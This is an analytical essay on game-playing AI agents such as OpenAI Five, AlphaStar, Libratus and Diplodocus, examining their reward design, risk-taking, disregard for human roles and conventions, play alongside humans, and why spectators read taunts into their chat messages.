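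An agent can learn how large a safety margin to keep without anybody specifying one. In a well-known example from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, a program must walk along the top of a cliff. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, and one move in ten is random. A method that learns from the moves it actually makes, including the random ones, settles on a longer path away from the edge. Q-learning, which values each position as if only the best moves will follow, learns the short path along the edge and falls off more often during training. OpenAI Five also learned from the moves it actually made, so it should have learned to leave room for its own slips, and to leave less room as its play became more accurate. Human players make larger slips, so they need a larger margin.

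### What did a death cost OpenAI Five?

Perhaps the designers simply made dying too cheap. Berner and colleagues published the weights of the shaped reward, including these:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the match | +5 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Gaining gold | +0.006 per unit |
| Gaining experience | +0.002 per unit |
| Going from no health to full health | +2 |

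These are from the 2019 system, but the team set up the reward at the start of the project and made only minor changes to it later.

The reward for a kill has a minus sign because a kill also brings gold and experience, and the team thought the rewards for these were already too high. If a kill yields 200 gold and 200 experience, for instance, the killer receives 1.2 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 1 point.

Health did not count evenly. A hero with a fraction *x* of its full health had a health score of

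x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴

which rises from 0 to 2. Falling from full health to 90 per cent costs 0.10 points, while losing the last 10 per cent costs 0.44. The designers had therefore made the last bit of health more than four times as valuable as the first. If anything, this discouraged near-death play.

If a hero with a tenth of its health left dies, it loses 0.44 points for the health and 1 for the death, then returns to the game with full health. If that recovery counts like any other, it adds 2 points, so the hero gains 0.56 overall. If the hero walks home and heals instead, it gains 1.56. Dying therefore scores 1 point less than retreating, and the hero also misses whatever it could have earned while waiting to return. One point is the reward for about 167 gold, roughly the amount a hero gets for killing four creeps.

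A hero's death also lowers its team's reward through the enemy's gain, because OpenAI subtracted the enemies' average reward from each hero's own. The killer's 1 point takes 0.2 from each of the five heroes on the other side, so the dying hero's team loses about 2 points in all. Likewise, a kill is worth about 2 points to the killer's team, so trading one hero for another comes out even. If a fight must end with one death or the other, joining it is therefore worthwhile when the chance of success is above 50 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in the earlier example. A person who hates dying more than he enjoys killing will want better odds.

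A death mattered less, relative to the result, as the match went on. After the subtraction, a hero received +5 for a win and −5 for a loss, a difference of 10, but the discount factor shrank distant rewards. With a horizon of six minutes and 20 minutes left to play, that difference was worth only about 0.36, so a death at −1 outweighed it almost three times over. The team also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes that had passed. Forty minutes into a match, the penalty for a death was 0.13, while the difference between winning and losing two minutes later was worth about 7.2. Losing a hero was then as bad as a drop of 2 percentage points in the chance to win.

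The reward penalized early deaths heavily compared with the final result, so that penalty can't explain why the agent dived from the first wave. More likely, the dives brought in enough gold, experience and kills to outweigh the deaths. It also helps that dead heroes return fastest early in a match, even without a buyback.

### Is the agent seeking risk?

An agent that maximises its chance of winning sometimes behaves as if it were risk-seeking, meaning that it prefers an uncertain result to a certain one of the same average value. At other times it does the opposite. Nothing in the reward gives it a preference for risk, although people often call agents risk-seeking when they fight on almost dead.

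The reason is that a lead does not translate evenly into a chance of winning. Suppose, for illustration, that a team with a gold lead of *L* wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−L/5000))

and that it can take an even gamble, winning or losing 5,000 gold.

| Gold lead | Chance of winning without the gamble | Average chance with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −10,000 | 11.9% | 15.8% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
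| +10,000 | 88.1% | 84.2% |

The gamble leaves the team's average gold unchanged in all three situations, so an agent rewarded for gold alone would be indifferent to it. The losing team should take the gamble, because it is likely to lose anyway and a setback does little further harm, but the leading team should refuse. OpenAI Five's reward combined gold with victory, so its policy could have ended up anywhere between indifference and playing only to win. Compared with a perfect player, it may have gambled too little when behind and too much when ahead.

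OpenAI Five continuously estimated its chance of winning, so one could test whether its dives became more frequent as the estimate fell. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The estimate varied widely even on that one day in August 2018. It was 76 per cent before the second game and 92 per cent after the opening minutes. In the third game, for which the audience chose a deliberately bad set of heroes for the agent, it was 2.9 per cent, and the humans won easily. PC Gamer's account does not describe how, if at all, the agent's style changed in that game.

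Spectators can misjudge how risky such play is, as the first game against OG in April 2019 suggests. Another OpenAI team member in nadipity's thread recalled that the agent estimated its chance of winning at 95 per cent when most people thought the game was even. Shortly afterwards it won a team fight and pushed into the enemy base, which looked to spectators like a bold attack in a close game. If the agent's estimate was right, a player interested only in winning would have avoided gambles at that point, so either the attack was safer than it looked or the agent was less careful with its lead than it should have been.

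The evidence from Go is somewhat better. DeepMind's AlphaGo was trained to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. During its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, commentators saw it give away points when it was comfortably ahead, which is a way of playing safe in Go. In the one game it lost, after its position had collapsed, it made a series of moves that professionals considered plain mistakes. These may have been attempts to win that could succeed only if Lee blundered. But a single defeat is very little evidence, and the moves were bad gambles even for a player who would otherwise lose.

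Generals.io would allow a cleaner comparison, because Straka and colleagues trained agents to play it both with and without shaped reward. Comparing recordings of the two kinds of agent when they were similarly far ahead or behind would show whether the shaped reward changes how much risk an agent takes.

### The margin that experts keep

Dharna and colleagues explain more generally why such agents seem reckless. Reinforcement learning favours the strategy with the highest average reward. People facing risk often use rules of thumb that give extra weight to the worst outcome, so human experts keep a wide safety margin and get more consistent results. The agents gain additional reward by playing within that margin. Dharna and colleagues base this argument on two cases from outside video games, a Diplomacy opening and a habit in poker.

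Germany traditionally relies on armies in Diplomacy, since it has neighbours on several sides. Diplodocus, the agent that plays without messages, built mainly fleets in the early game and sent them against Scandinavia. Fleets are little use for defending Germany, so the plan left its western border weak and depended on France not attacking. Most French players had an opportunity to attack but didn't take it. The expert Markus Zijlstra explains that they did not see a Germany with fleets as a threat.

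Zijlstra thinks that experienced players, himself included, could improve their average results by copying the opening. But he has adopted only a milder version, and hates the idea of throwing away a game in which he would otherwise do very well. He says players learn with experience to hang back until they know which neighbour is friendly, because this makes their results more consistent. His choice is good evidence for the argument about margins, because he is an expert turning down a risky line that he believes is better on average. However, this is one person's judgement, without figures for how often the opening succeeded.

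When Diplodocus played England in one game, it abandoned its entire homeland, which left it unable to build new units. It then fought its way back in and finished in a very strong position.

Libratus, a poker program, beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em in 2017. Noam Brown, one of its makers, recalls that people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the full pot, or perhaps one and a half times the pot if they felt adventurous. Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. Such *overbets* had a bad reputation because weak players make them for no reason. Professionals holding the second-best possible hand spent minutes wondering whether the program was bluffing.

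A standard simplified model of poker shows why the bet can be sound. One player holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, the pot is 100 dollars, and the other player can only call or fold. If the bet is 100 dollars, the opponent's best strategy is to call half the time, so the unbeatable hand earns 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150 dollars on average. If the bet is 10,000 dollars, the opponent should call only about 1 time in 101, but the hand earns about 199 dollars on average because each call adds so much. The bettor has to bluff in almost half of these huge bets to keep the opponent from always folding, so even perfect play in this model can lose 10,000 dollars in one hand.

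Libratus and Diplodocus took different kinds of risk. Libratus computed its strategy with a game-theory algorithm that aims at an equilibrium, so its overbets did not depend on the professionals making a particular mistake. It accepted large swings from hand to hand, but its average result was fairly safe whatever the opponent did. How well Diplodocus's fleets did depended on whether France attacked. If French players learned to attack, Diplodocus's average result would fall, as the 2017 baiting bot's did when its opponents stopped attacking.

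Near-death play in Dota could involve either sort of risk. A hero that attacks with a true 75 per cent chance of success accepts that its results will vary, as Libratus did. A hero that survives only because enemies rarely look for it in a certain place relies on their habits. OpenAI Five trained against copies of itself, so it may have learned which risks those copies failed to punish. Some of those risks would be smaller against people than in training, and others would be larger.

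### A match with human eyes and hands

A proposed match in League of Legends, a five-against-five game much like Dota 2, would help to separate precision from strategy. According to Sheep Esports, Elon Musk announced on 25 November 2025 that he wanted Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, to play the game's best human team in 2026. T1, the reigning world champions, accepted. Grok would see the monitor only through a camera, with vision no better than 20/20, and could not react or click faster than a human.

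These conditions would remove many of the advantages OpenAI Five had. Grok would have to read health from a bar and would see only the part of the map on the screen. If agents fight on at very low health mainly because they have precise information, an agent under these limits should retreat earlier. If it still dived and fought on at very low health, and won, the explanation would have to be its willingness to accept deaths that people avoid.

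The limits would not make the contest fully equal. A camera takes in the whole screen at once, while a person sees sharply only near where they are looking. A cap on clicking speed does not limit accuracy, and Grok could still estimate damage better than a person from the same picture. Grok is also a different agent in a different game, so its style could differ from OpenAI Five's for many other reasons. A more informative test would be to train one agent twice, once with exact health readings and once with readings blurred by a known amount. If the health level at which it retreats rose in proportion to the blur, precision would explain most of the behaviour.

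No report of the match had appeared by early December 2026. In October, BriefTea's *Tesla's Optimus AI plays Counter-Strike and Diablo by watching, says Musk* reported Musk's statement that Tesla's screen-watching software was still learning League of Legends. Musk showed no video or scores. *L'IA de Tesla et SpaceX a passé trois heures à jouer* (Imperatrice, 2026) reported that Tesla and SpaceX broadcast a related system, Groktimus, playing the action game Diablo IV for three hours on 1 December.

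Groktimus works from video of the screen and sends mouse and keyboard commands, without access to the game's memory or internal interfaces. *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！* (henry, 2026) describes a small, fast network that handles the last five seconds of video and a larger Grok model that plans. Some viewers doubted that the software had been in control throughout, since the display of its key presses showed only that commands were reaching the game. The broadcast tested whether software can play a fast game from the picture alone, as the League of Legends match would require. But Groktimus was fighting monsters alongside three human players, so it faced no human opponents who could punish a hero for staying too long.

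## Why do agents ignore roles and other human conventions?

Human Dota 2 teams give each player a *role*, which determines, among other things, who may collect gold. OpenAI Five followed these roles only loosely in its two games against OG in April 2019.

### Why human teams starve their supports

Players number the positions in a team from 1 to 5, in order of priority for gold. The first three are *cores*, who spend the opening minutes killing creeps. The last two are *supports*, who protect the cores, leave most of the creeps to them, and spend their own small income on things the whole team needs, such as *wards*, which reveal part of the map.

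Gold is scarce because only one hero can get the last hit on each creep. A reader of Dotabuff, a Dota statistics site, explained in a comment on its analysis of the OG match that some heroes, such as Oracle and Warlock, play much the same with or without items, while others are weak without them and extremely strong with them. A team therefore gets more from its gold when it goes to the heroes who gain the most from items.

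Concentrating the gold has a drawback. In LiquidDota's *Jerax Interviewed after playing OpenAI*, the OG player JerAx said that when everyone has items, an enemy can't win simply by neutralising one player.

A made-up example shows when each approach works better. Suppose a team has 10,000 gold, and each coin adds 1 unit of fighting strength to an ordinary hero but 1.5 to its main core. If the core gets 6,000 and the other four get 1,000 each, the team's strength is 9,000 + 4,000 = 13,000. If everyone gets 2,000, it is 3,000 + 8,000 = 11,000. Now let *q* be the probability that the enemy takes the core out of the fight at the start. The average strengths are

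13,000 − 9,000q and 11,000 − 3,000q

Feeding the core is better than sharing when q is below one third, equally good at one third, and worse above it. An opponent that can reliably pick out and disable one hero, as OpenAI Five often could, makes the human convention of feeding the core less attractive.

### The two games against OG

Dotabuff concluded from the replays that OpenAI Five had mostly arrived at the same strategies that people had developed over 15 years. It sent one hero to the middle lane and two to each side lane, and competed for the usual power-ups. It also found at least one fairly new professional tactic. OpenAI (2018) reported that the June 2018 version repeatedly gave up its own safer lane to gain control of the enemy's. The commentator Blitz said he had learned this tactic only after eight years of play, when a professional team told him about it.

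Human players usually choose a lane, perhaps switch once, and otherwise stay there to collect gold. According to Dotabuff, OpenAI Five began looking for chances to attack in other lanes as soon as a hero reached level 3, and it sent cores as readily as supports. This makes economic sense because when one of two heroes leaves a lane, the other still collects the experience there, and a kill elsewhere usually brings in more than a teleport scroll costs. Berner and colleagues also mention frequent movement across the map as one of the final agent's main differences from human players. The Chinese team CDEC had already come second at the 2015 world championship with a core player who moved around constantly.

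The agent also spread gold more evenly among its heroes. The Game Haus's *OpenAI Five vs OG* (2019) compared the heroes' net worth (gold plus the value of their equipment) at the end of the 38-minute first game. The gap between the richest and poorest hero was just over 7,000 on the agent's side and over 18,000 on OG's. Human supports often hold back so that a core can land the killing blow and take the larger reward. The agent's supports attacked at full strength, and whichever hero struck last got the gold.

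That comparison covers one game, which the agent won, and winning fights gives supports extra gold. But Dotabuff saw the same pattern earlier in the games. None of the agent's supports were still at level 3 without boots after ten minutes, and its five heroes together generally had more than OG's. The differences among the agent's heroes grew later, but never as much as in a human team.

Berner and colleagues report that this evenness decreased as the agent improved and began to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes, which is also common in human play. The June 2018 version had given supports a lot of early gold and experience, which OpenAI thought let the team's damage peak sooner. Training seems to have moved the agent towards the human arrangement, but not all the way.

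OG's players were also surprised by how often the agent bought back dead heroes. From about level nine, its dead heroes returned at once, teleported back onto the map and went to kill creeps. Human players who do this have usually lost their temper. Player.One (2019) noted that human teams rarely buy back early in tournaments. During the match, OpenAI's Greg Brockman wrote that in test games "the bots buy back, the humans laugh, and then the humans lose" (Player.One, 2019). Dot Esports credited buybacks with swinging the first game by keeping heroes in the fight long enough to win it.

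### Which of these habits did the agent learn?

People who watch an agent tend to credit it with everything its heroes do. In OpenAI Five, scripts made some of the decisions that spectators discussed. The division in April 2019 was as follows:

| Decision | Made by |
|---|---|
| Moving between lanes | Policy |
| Taking creeps and kills | Policy |
| Buying back | Policy (a script until December 2018) |
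| Placing wards | Policy |
| Buying wards and healing items | Script |
| Choosing equipment | Script |
| Choosing which ability to improve | Script |

A script bought the agent's wards, but one reader commenting on Dotabuff's article praised the heroes as unselfish for buying them whenever the team needed them. The script followed a human convention, since the poorest heroes in human teams usually buy the wards. It chose buyers using the network's prediction of how the five heroes would rank in wealth at the end of the game. OpenAI's engineers had thus written part of the support's role into the agent.

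Viper, one of the heroes, improved his attacking ability first because he was following a fixed schedule of improvements. People first improve the ability that helps him collect gold, so another reader took the agent's choice as proof that it valued kills over gold. OpenAI varied these schedules at random in training, but only to get the agent used to opponents with different ones.

The scripts partly depended on the agent. nadipity explained that the team tried different purchases, compared how often the agent won with each, and kept the ones that suited it. OpenAI also experimented with letting the policy choose its own equipment, with promising results, but ran out of time before the OG match.

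By contrast, the agents learned to move between lanes, to the developers' surprise. One developer said in nadipity's thread that the team had expected this to be extremely hard, since a hero that leaves its lane loses reward at first and gains only if the move succeeds. Placing wards was harder than the team had expected. Heroes sometimes put four wards in the same spot, and the team's best guess was that the heroes were emptying their item slots to make room for better items.

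The agent also learned when to use buybacks. When OpenAI first transferred control of them from a script to the agent, it used them worse than the script had. Because both sides in training now bought back badly, the agent began to adapt the rest of its strategy to such games, and its overall skill fell. OpenAI then gradually raised the share of training games with the change from none to all.

The shaped reward probably encouraged buybacks, because it counted gold when a hero gained it and subtracted nothing when the hero spent it. If a hero returns 40 seconds early and earns 400 gold and 400 experience in that time, this is worth 2.4 + 0.8 = 3.2 points at the weights given earlier, before OpenAI's adjustments for time and team. The buyback reduces the reward only later, when the hero has weaker equipment and does less well in fights.

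Brockman similarly explained that the agent generally favours short-term gains, while human teams plan for the long term. This can only be partly right, because OpenAI had lengthened the agent's horizon to 14 minutes by the end of training, so a loss several minutes away still counted for a good deal. An early buyback may also be cheaper for a team like this one. Dotabuff pointed out that with the gold spread evenly, buying back even a core did not cost too much.

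### How team spirit divides the reward

OpenAI controlled how far the heroes shared their rewards through a number it called *team spirit*, written τ. If ρᵢ is hero *i*'s own reward and ρ̄ is the average of the team's five rewards, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

If a kill is worth 1 point to the killer and nothing to the four teammates, the team average is 0.2. With τ at 0, the killer keeps the whole point. With τ at 0.3, the killer gets 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76 and each teammate gets 0.06. With τ at 1, all five players get 0.2 each.

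Setting τ to 1 from the start would match the aim of winning as a team, but a hero would then also receive reward for a kill on the far side of the map, and the update would strengthen whatever that hero was doing at the time. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* describes team spirit as a way to manage this problem, known as *credit assignment*. In OpenAI's small-scale tests, a team spirit of 0 gave the fastest progress at the beginning, but values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. In the main training run, OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1.

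With τ at 1, the reward for gold is the same whoever collects it. A support that holds back for a core gains nothing immediately and may let the enemy escape. Holding back helps only if the core's better equipment earns more later. With τ at 0, the support has a direct reason to take the gold itself. Neither setting directly rewards a support for giving up gold, so agents have to learn the rule that human teams teach their supports from its effect on fights many minutes later, if they learn it at all.

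Team spirit also changes how much gold is worth compared with buildings. Destroying one of the outermost towers earned every hero on the team 2.25 points, while each unit of gold earned 0.006 for the hero who collected it. With τ at 0, destroying a tower is worth as much to a hero as collecting 375 gold. With τ at 1, the reward for gold is split five ways but every hero still gets the full reward for the tower, so the tower is worth as much as 1,875 gold. As OpenAI raised team spirit, the heroes had more reason to leave their creeps and attack a tower together.

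Still, shared reward can't be the origin of the group attacks, because Berner and colleagues say that the agent already favoured large group fights early in training, when team spirit was low. They also trained a smaller agent with no shaped reward, only a win or a loss. They watched its games and report that it opened less well but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. They do not say how it distributed gold among its heroes. If it did so as equally as OpenAI Five, the weights in the shaped reward would not be the main cause of the equal split.

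### Training without human teammates

OpenAI Five's heroes had only played alongside copies of themselves. The five copies received almost the same observations, plus an input that identified the hero each one controlled. They had no channel for sending messages, although the later network combined part of the information from all five before each copy chose its action.

This probably made roles less useful. People can't be sure what their teammates are about to do, and they have little time to ask. JerAx said that the agent's constant pressure made it very hard for OG's players to tell each other what they wanted to do. With roles, players know much of this in advance. A support who knows that the core will take the next creep, for example, can look elsewhere. Copies of one policy can anticipate each other without fixed roles because each has learned from millions of games how the others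 respond to a given situation.

The training games also made fixed roles hard to learn. OpenAI drew each team at random from the pool of heroes, without ensuring a suitable mix of cores and supports. There are 6,188 ways to choose five heroes from 17. If five of the 17 are natural supports, only 2,200 of these teams, or 36 per cent, contain exactly two supports. An agent that could play only in the standard formation would have been poorly suited to most of its games. Against OG, OpenAI Five put Gyrocopter and Sven in the same lane, neither of which is a traditional support.

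The agent also didn't learn to use the lanes entirely by itself. At one stage, all five of its heroes stayed together in one lane and fought anyone who came near, which brought quick rewards but left the gold in the other lanes uncollected. OpenAI responded by randomly assigning each hero to one or more lanes during training, until a randomly chosen time in the game. A hero lost 0.15 points for every second it spent in the wrong lane, so seven seconds there reduced its score slightly more than dying did. This discouraged grouping and gave every hero practice in every lane. A later test showed little benefit from the assignments, so the agent might have learned to spread out without them.

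In *What to pay attention to in the OpenAI Five Benchmark*, written before the first public match in August 2018, Smerity predicted this kind of divergence. He estimated that people played about 20 million games of Dota a day and that the agent played over 2 million against itself, with almost no contact between the two. A tactic that looked strange to people might therefore be a precaution against something other bots did. It might be generally better than the human alternative, or useful only against those bots.

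One developer said that because the agent had played only against itself, it greatly underestimated how strong a five-hero attack would be against people, who coordinate a defence less well. By his account, it should have attacked as a group even more often than it did. JerAx thought there was a similar error in the win probabilities the agent announced. He thought it was judging the position as if it faced a copy of itself, and that OG's real chances in the first game were much better than it calculated.

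### Did the pool of 17 heroes make roles unnecessary?

Many players doubted that this style would work in the full game. Some of Dotabuff's readers argued that the 17 available heroes favoured early group attacks, because the pool left out many heroes that can quickly kill a wave of creeps and so defend a tower alone. One such hero, Keeper of the Light, might hold off five attackers until a well-fed core became too strong to fight. The rules also excluded items that create illusions or control extra units. Irpan (2019) argued more generally that strategies learned with a small pool may not carry over to the full game, which limits what people can learn from them. He also wondered whether the early buybacks were a real discovery or just the bot "playing weird".

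The objection is reasonable, but it does not explain the difference between the two teams, because OG chose from the same 17 heroes and still ended the first game with a gap of over 18,000. If the pool made even shares of gold the better choice, OG's players failed to adjust, perhaps because they had learned their roles in the full game. JerAx called the rule that cores collect gold and supports do not "a very strong habit" that is not right in every game. He said the agent had convinced him that there were better ways to play, though he had long thought that human teams distributed their gold badly.

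According to OpenAI, versions trained with up to 25 heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players after several weeks, but did not improve fast enough to be ready for OG. In a separate test, early training was about 20 per cent slower with 80 heroes than with 17. These results suggest that the method could have coped with a larger pool. They don't show whether gold would still have been evenly spread, because OpenAI published only measures of skill. To test the objection, someone would need to train two agents that differ only in their hero pools, with strong defenders and heroes that depend on expensive equipment in only one pool, and compare the gap in gold between the richest and poorest heroes at the same minute of the game.

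### Extra workers in StarCraft II

AlphaStar's most discussed departure from human practice was building more workers than human players usually do. A StarCraft II base normally has eight mineral patches, and two workers can mine a patch without getting in each other's way. Human players therefore treat 16 workers on minerals as full and send any more to a new base. A third worker on each patch, 24 in total, still adds some income, though much less. In its matches against professionals in the winter of 2018–19, AlphaStar often went well past 16 before it expanded.

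The extra workers act as insurance against raids. Suppose that each of the first 16 workers brings in 55 minerals a minute and each one after that adds 20. A worker costs 50 minerals, so an extra one takes two and a half minutes to pay for itself, compared with less than one minute for a normal one. If a raid kills three workers, a base with 16 loses 3 × 55 = 165 minerals a minute, while a base with 20 loses only 3 × 20 = 60, because the surviving extras take the dead workers' places. Extra workers can also move to a new base as soon as it is finished and earn the full rate there.

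DeepMind reported that its agents favoured quick, risky attacks early in training, but strategies with larger economies later replaced them. OpenAI Five similarly moved from constant group fights to collecting resources more patiently. In both cases, the early style probably worked because untrained opponents defended badly.

AlphaStar had less freedom to invent openings than OpenAI Five had to invent teamwork. Berner and colleagues note that, during training, DeepMind tied the order in which AlphaStar constructed buildings to statistics from human games. Some of AlphaStar's strategies depended on control that people can't match. It won with large groups of Stalkers, a basic unit that normally loses to the units AlphaStar's opponent had built, by pulling damaged ones out of the fight at the right moment. Irpan thought this showed how strong Stalkers could be, but noted that it seemed to require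 very precise control. People could copy AlphaStar's use of extra workers much more easily, because it requires no special skill.

### What makes a habit a convention?

The American philosopher David Lewis gave the standard definition of a convention in *Convention* (1969). A regular way of acting in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do. There must also be an alternative that people could have followed for the same reasons. Driving on the left is a convention because driving on the right would work equally well if everybody did it.

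By this definition, stopping at 16 workers is a rule of thumb rather than a convention, and it can be wrong. The players in a one-on-one game are opponents with nothing to coordinate, and building 20 workers helps or hurts a player whether or not the other side does the same. Dota's roles are partly a rule of thumb and partly a convention. Some heroes gain more from gold than others, whatever anyone expects. But when two players are near the same creep, agreeing on who takes it often matters more than who does.

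A small example isolates the part that depends on agreement. Two teammates find some gold, and each decides, without talking, whether to take it or leave it. Both receive the same score:

| | Second player takes | Second player leaves |
|---|---|---|
| First player takes | 1 | 3 |
| First player leaves | 3 | 0 |

"First" and "second" refer only to players' places in the team list. Suppose human players have a convention that the first player takes the gold, and two people who follow it always score 3. A pair of agents trained together might learn instead that the second player takes it. They would also always score 3, so the score doesn't favour either convention.

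The agents learn one convention or the other by chance. Let *p* be the probability that a player's partner takes the gold. Taking it as well scores p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p on average, and leaving it scores 3p, so leaving is better when p is above 0.6. If the second player happens to take the gold more than 60 per cent of the time during random exploration early in training, the first player learns to leave it. That makes taking it even better for the second player, and the pair settles into this pattern. With slightly different luck, they would settle on the human convention.

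When a person and an agent play together and the person is first, both take the gold, the person because first players do and the agent because second players do, so they score 1. If the agent is first, each leaves the gold for the other and they score 0. Over many rounds with randomly assigned places, they average 0.5, although each is an excellent partner for its own kind.

A player who doesn't know a partner's convention can do better by ignoring conventions. Either kind of partner takes the gold half the time, so a player who always takes it scores 1 in half the rounds and 3 in the other half, for an average of 2. Always taking the gold is the best choice for the team in that situation, even though it looks selfish. It works only if the partner doesn't reason the same way, because two such players would both take the gold every time and score 1.

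The example also shows how a bad convention can survive. A core who doubts that supports should have little gold can't change the arrangement alone, because a support who still expects the core to take the gold will leave it. All the players have to switch together, which happens automatically when training five copies of one network, since each update changes all five.

Lewis was writing about people, who have expectations and preferences. OpenAI Five may have had neither in his sense, but training adjusted its policy to how its copies behaved. That is enough to produce the same pattern, and the same difficulty when a partner behaves differently.

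### What happened when people played beside OpenAI Five?

OpenAI tried teams of humans and agents in public on the day of the OG match. Two commentators, Sheever and Blitz, played with three copies of the agent against two others, Capitalist and ODPixel, who also had three. OpenAI had considered such a match the year before but had assumed the agent would need special training for it. It used the agent unchanged and was very surprised by how well this worked. Its testers said they felt supported by the agent and learned from playing with it.

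Sheever said that Viper, controlled by the agent, once died trying to help her. She joked that he must have thought she knew what she was doing, when she didn't. "But, you know, he believed in me," she said, adding that human teammates did not often do that. A less flattering explanation is the way the agent was trained. With team spirit at 1, a hero's death takes the same fifth of a point from every member of the team, so dying for a teammate is worthwhile if the teammate can use it to gain more than the team lost. In training, the teammate was always a skilled copy of the agent. Viper probably did for Sheever what he would have done for a copy, but she could not take advantage of it.

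Mike Cook, an AI researcher who plays Dota, saw a weakness in the mixed teams of humans and agents. In a comment quoted in Dexerto's *AI program beats Dota 2 World Champions* (2019), he asked whether a good partner should work out the humans' plan and follow it, or lead and try to make the humans understand. The agent did neither, which Cook found understandable, since it had never needed to do either when playing with copies of itself.

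The gold example suggests how much trouble this could cause. A team of five contains ten pairs of players. With two people and three agents, six of those pairs are mixed. If each pair faced the gold decision equally often, the average score would be

(4 × 3 + 6 × 0.5) / 10 = 1.5

which is half of what five people or five agents would get. A single person among four agents would bring the average down only to 2. The actual matches evidently went better than this, presumably because most of Dota does not depend on arbitrary agreements. Killing a weakened enemy helps the team whoever strikes the blow, and the agent could see where its human teammates were and respond to them.

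The public played many more cooperative games. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports 35,466 of them over the April weekend when the agent was open to everyone, nearly five times the number played against it. OpenAI's developers said they had not fully studied how the agent behaved with people and hoped the weekend would provide data. But Berner and colleagues' paper, published that December, analyses only the competitive games. Nobody seems to have published how often the mixed teams won or whether they improved with practice.

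Wins alone would be a poor measure of coordination, because three very strong heroes can carry two weak ones. A better measure would be how often a person and an agent went for the same creep, or both left it, compared with pairs of people and pairs of agents. The count should fall as people gain experience. OpenAI had frozen the agent for the weekend, so it did not learn from these games and only the people could adapt. That may have made coordination easier. In the gold example, a person who works out the agent's rule can adopt it and score 3 from then on, but if both partners noticed the problem and switched rules at the same time, their rules would still differ.

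## Are the agents taunting their opponents?

Eighteen minutes into their first game against OpenAI Five in April 2019, OG's players killed one of its heroes and destroyed a tower. The Game Haus reported that they asked for a new estimate of OpenAI Five's chance of winning. Less than a minute later, after OpenAI Five won a fight, a message appeared in the game's chat: "We estimate the probability of winning to be above 95%." The crowd laughed, according to the article *The OpenAI Five*, and a commentator said the game looked even from a human perspective.

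### Who wrote the messages?

The agent could not have read OG's question or typed the message that looked like a boastful reply to it. The inputs that Berner and colleagues list for the agent include no chat, and its actions were things like moving, attacking, casting spells and using items. OpenAI's staff presumably wrote a separate program to post the messages. The Game Haus says that one appeared whenever the agent's estimated chance of winning passed a threshold. The announced figure was over 80 per cent after a couple of minutes and eventually rose to over 99.

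The estimate itself did come from the network. OpenAI added it in late June 2018 to find out what the network was predicting. The engineers trained an extra output to predict the match result, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. They split each match into 30-second segments, and only the last one showed who won. For every earlier segment, the target was the network's own estimate at the end of that segment. If that estimate was 0.9, for example, training moved the estimates within the segment towards 0.9. Over many games, the final results came to influence even the estimates for the opening minutes. Training this output had very little effect on the rest of the network, so the agent would probably have played much the same without it.

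The number also reflected OG's ability less than it seemed to, because part of the agent's confidence came from its own difficulty with one hero. OG's first pick in that game was Earthshaker, who can raise a wall of rock called Fissure. The pick immediately lifted the agent's estimated chance of winning from 52.8 to 65.1 per cent. Berner and colleagues explain that the agent had trouble with the shape of the wall, so Earthshaker was weak in its training games and it rated the hero poorly. OG's players might have used Earthshaker much better.

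The agent's chat messages of August 2018 are hard to explain as taunts. In the third game, which it played with a bad line-up of heroes chosen by the audience, its estimate of its chance of winning rose at one point from 2.9 to 17 per cent. GosuGamers' *Bots decimate Humans in the OpenAI exhibition match* reported that the agent kept announcing these poor odds in the chat, though a player trying to unsettle opponents would have kept quiet about them.

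Many people still took the messages as taunts, or enjoyed pretending to. The Game Haus covered them under the heading "Trash Talk". A reader of Dotabuff (2018) wrote a parody in which the agent blames the "toxic" Dota community and predicts a 99.99 per cent chance of winning any game. The Game Haus also pointed out that such messages can change how people play. A player who types a reply loses time, and one who goes after the boaster may ignore a more valuable target.

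OpenAI could have shown the estimate only to spectators. If the messages were taunts, the people who chose to show them to the opposing players did the taunting.

### Why do people see a motive?

Players expect taunts because human opponents often taunt. In Dota 2, a player who has just scored a kill or escaped an attack may type a question mark in the chat, as if to ask what the opponent was trying to do. Wang (2022), in *The Electric Brain*, found a reference to this custom in the most popular comment under OpenAI's 2017 video about its one-against-one bot. The commenter praised several of the bot's skills and then asked whether it could type "?" to everyone. In Super Smash Bros. Melee, a player can press a button to make any character taunt, which briefly leaves the character open to attack. The taunt is insulting partly because it shows that the player can take this risk.

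People also see motives when no custom suggests them. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box with a flap, then asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, and many told a story in which the large triangle bullied the other two shapes. The shapes had no faces or voices, so the students must have inferred the bullying from how the shapes moved.

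How much of a mind people see in an opponent also depends on what they think it is. Sören Krach and colleagues (2008) had people play a simple game against a computer, two kinds of robot and a human while a scanner recorded their brain activity. All four opponents chose at random, but activity in regions associated with thinking about other minds increased as the opponent became more humanlike.

Beliefs about intent also change what people do. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split some money and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Alan Sanfey and colleagues (2003) found that people rejected unfair offers more often when they thought a person had made them than when they thought a computer had. They lost the same amount either way, so they apparently wanted to punish a person for being unfair.

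People misread the agents in this way several times during the OpenAI matches. During the draft against OG, the host Sheever asked why the agent waited between picks as if it were thinking. The developer Brooke Chan explained that the agent chose instantly, and that OpenAI had added the pause to avoid rushing the human players. In August 2018, PC Gamer described a hero that stood still when a wall created by Fissure blocked its way, perhaps confused but "aware of its imminent demise". According to a participant in nadipity's thread, and an OpenAI developer who agreed, the agent did not receive the wall's position and could discover it only by trying to walk through it and failing.

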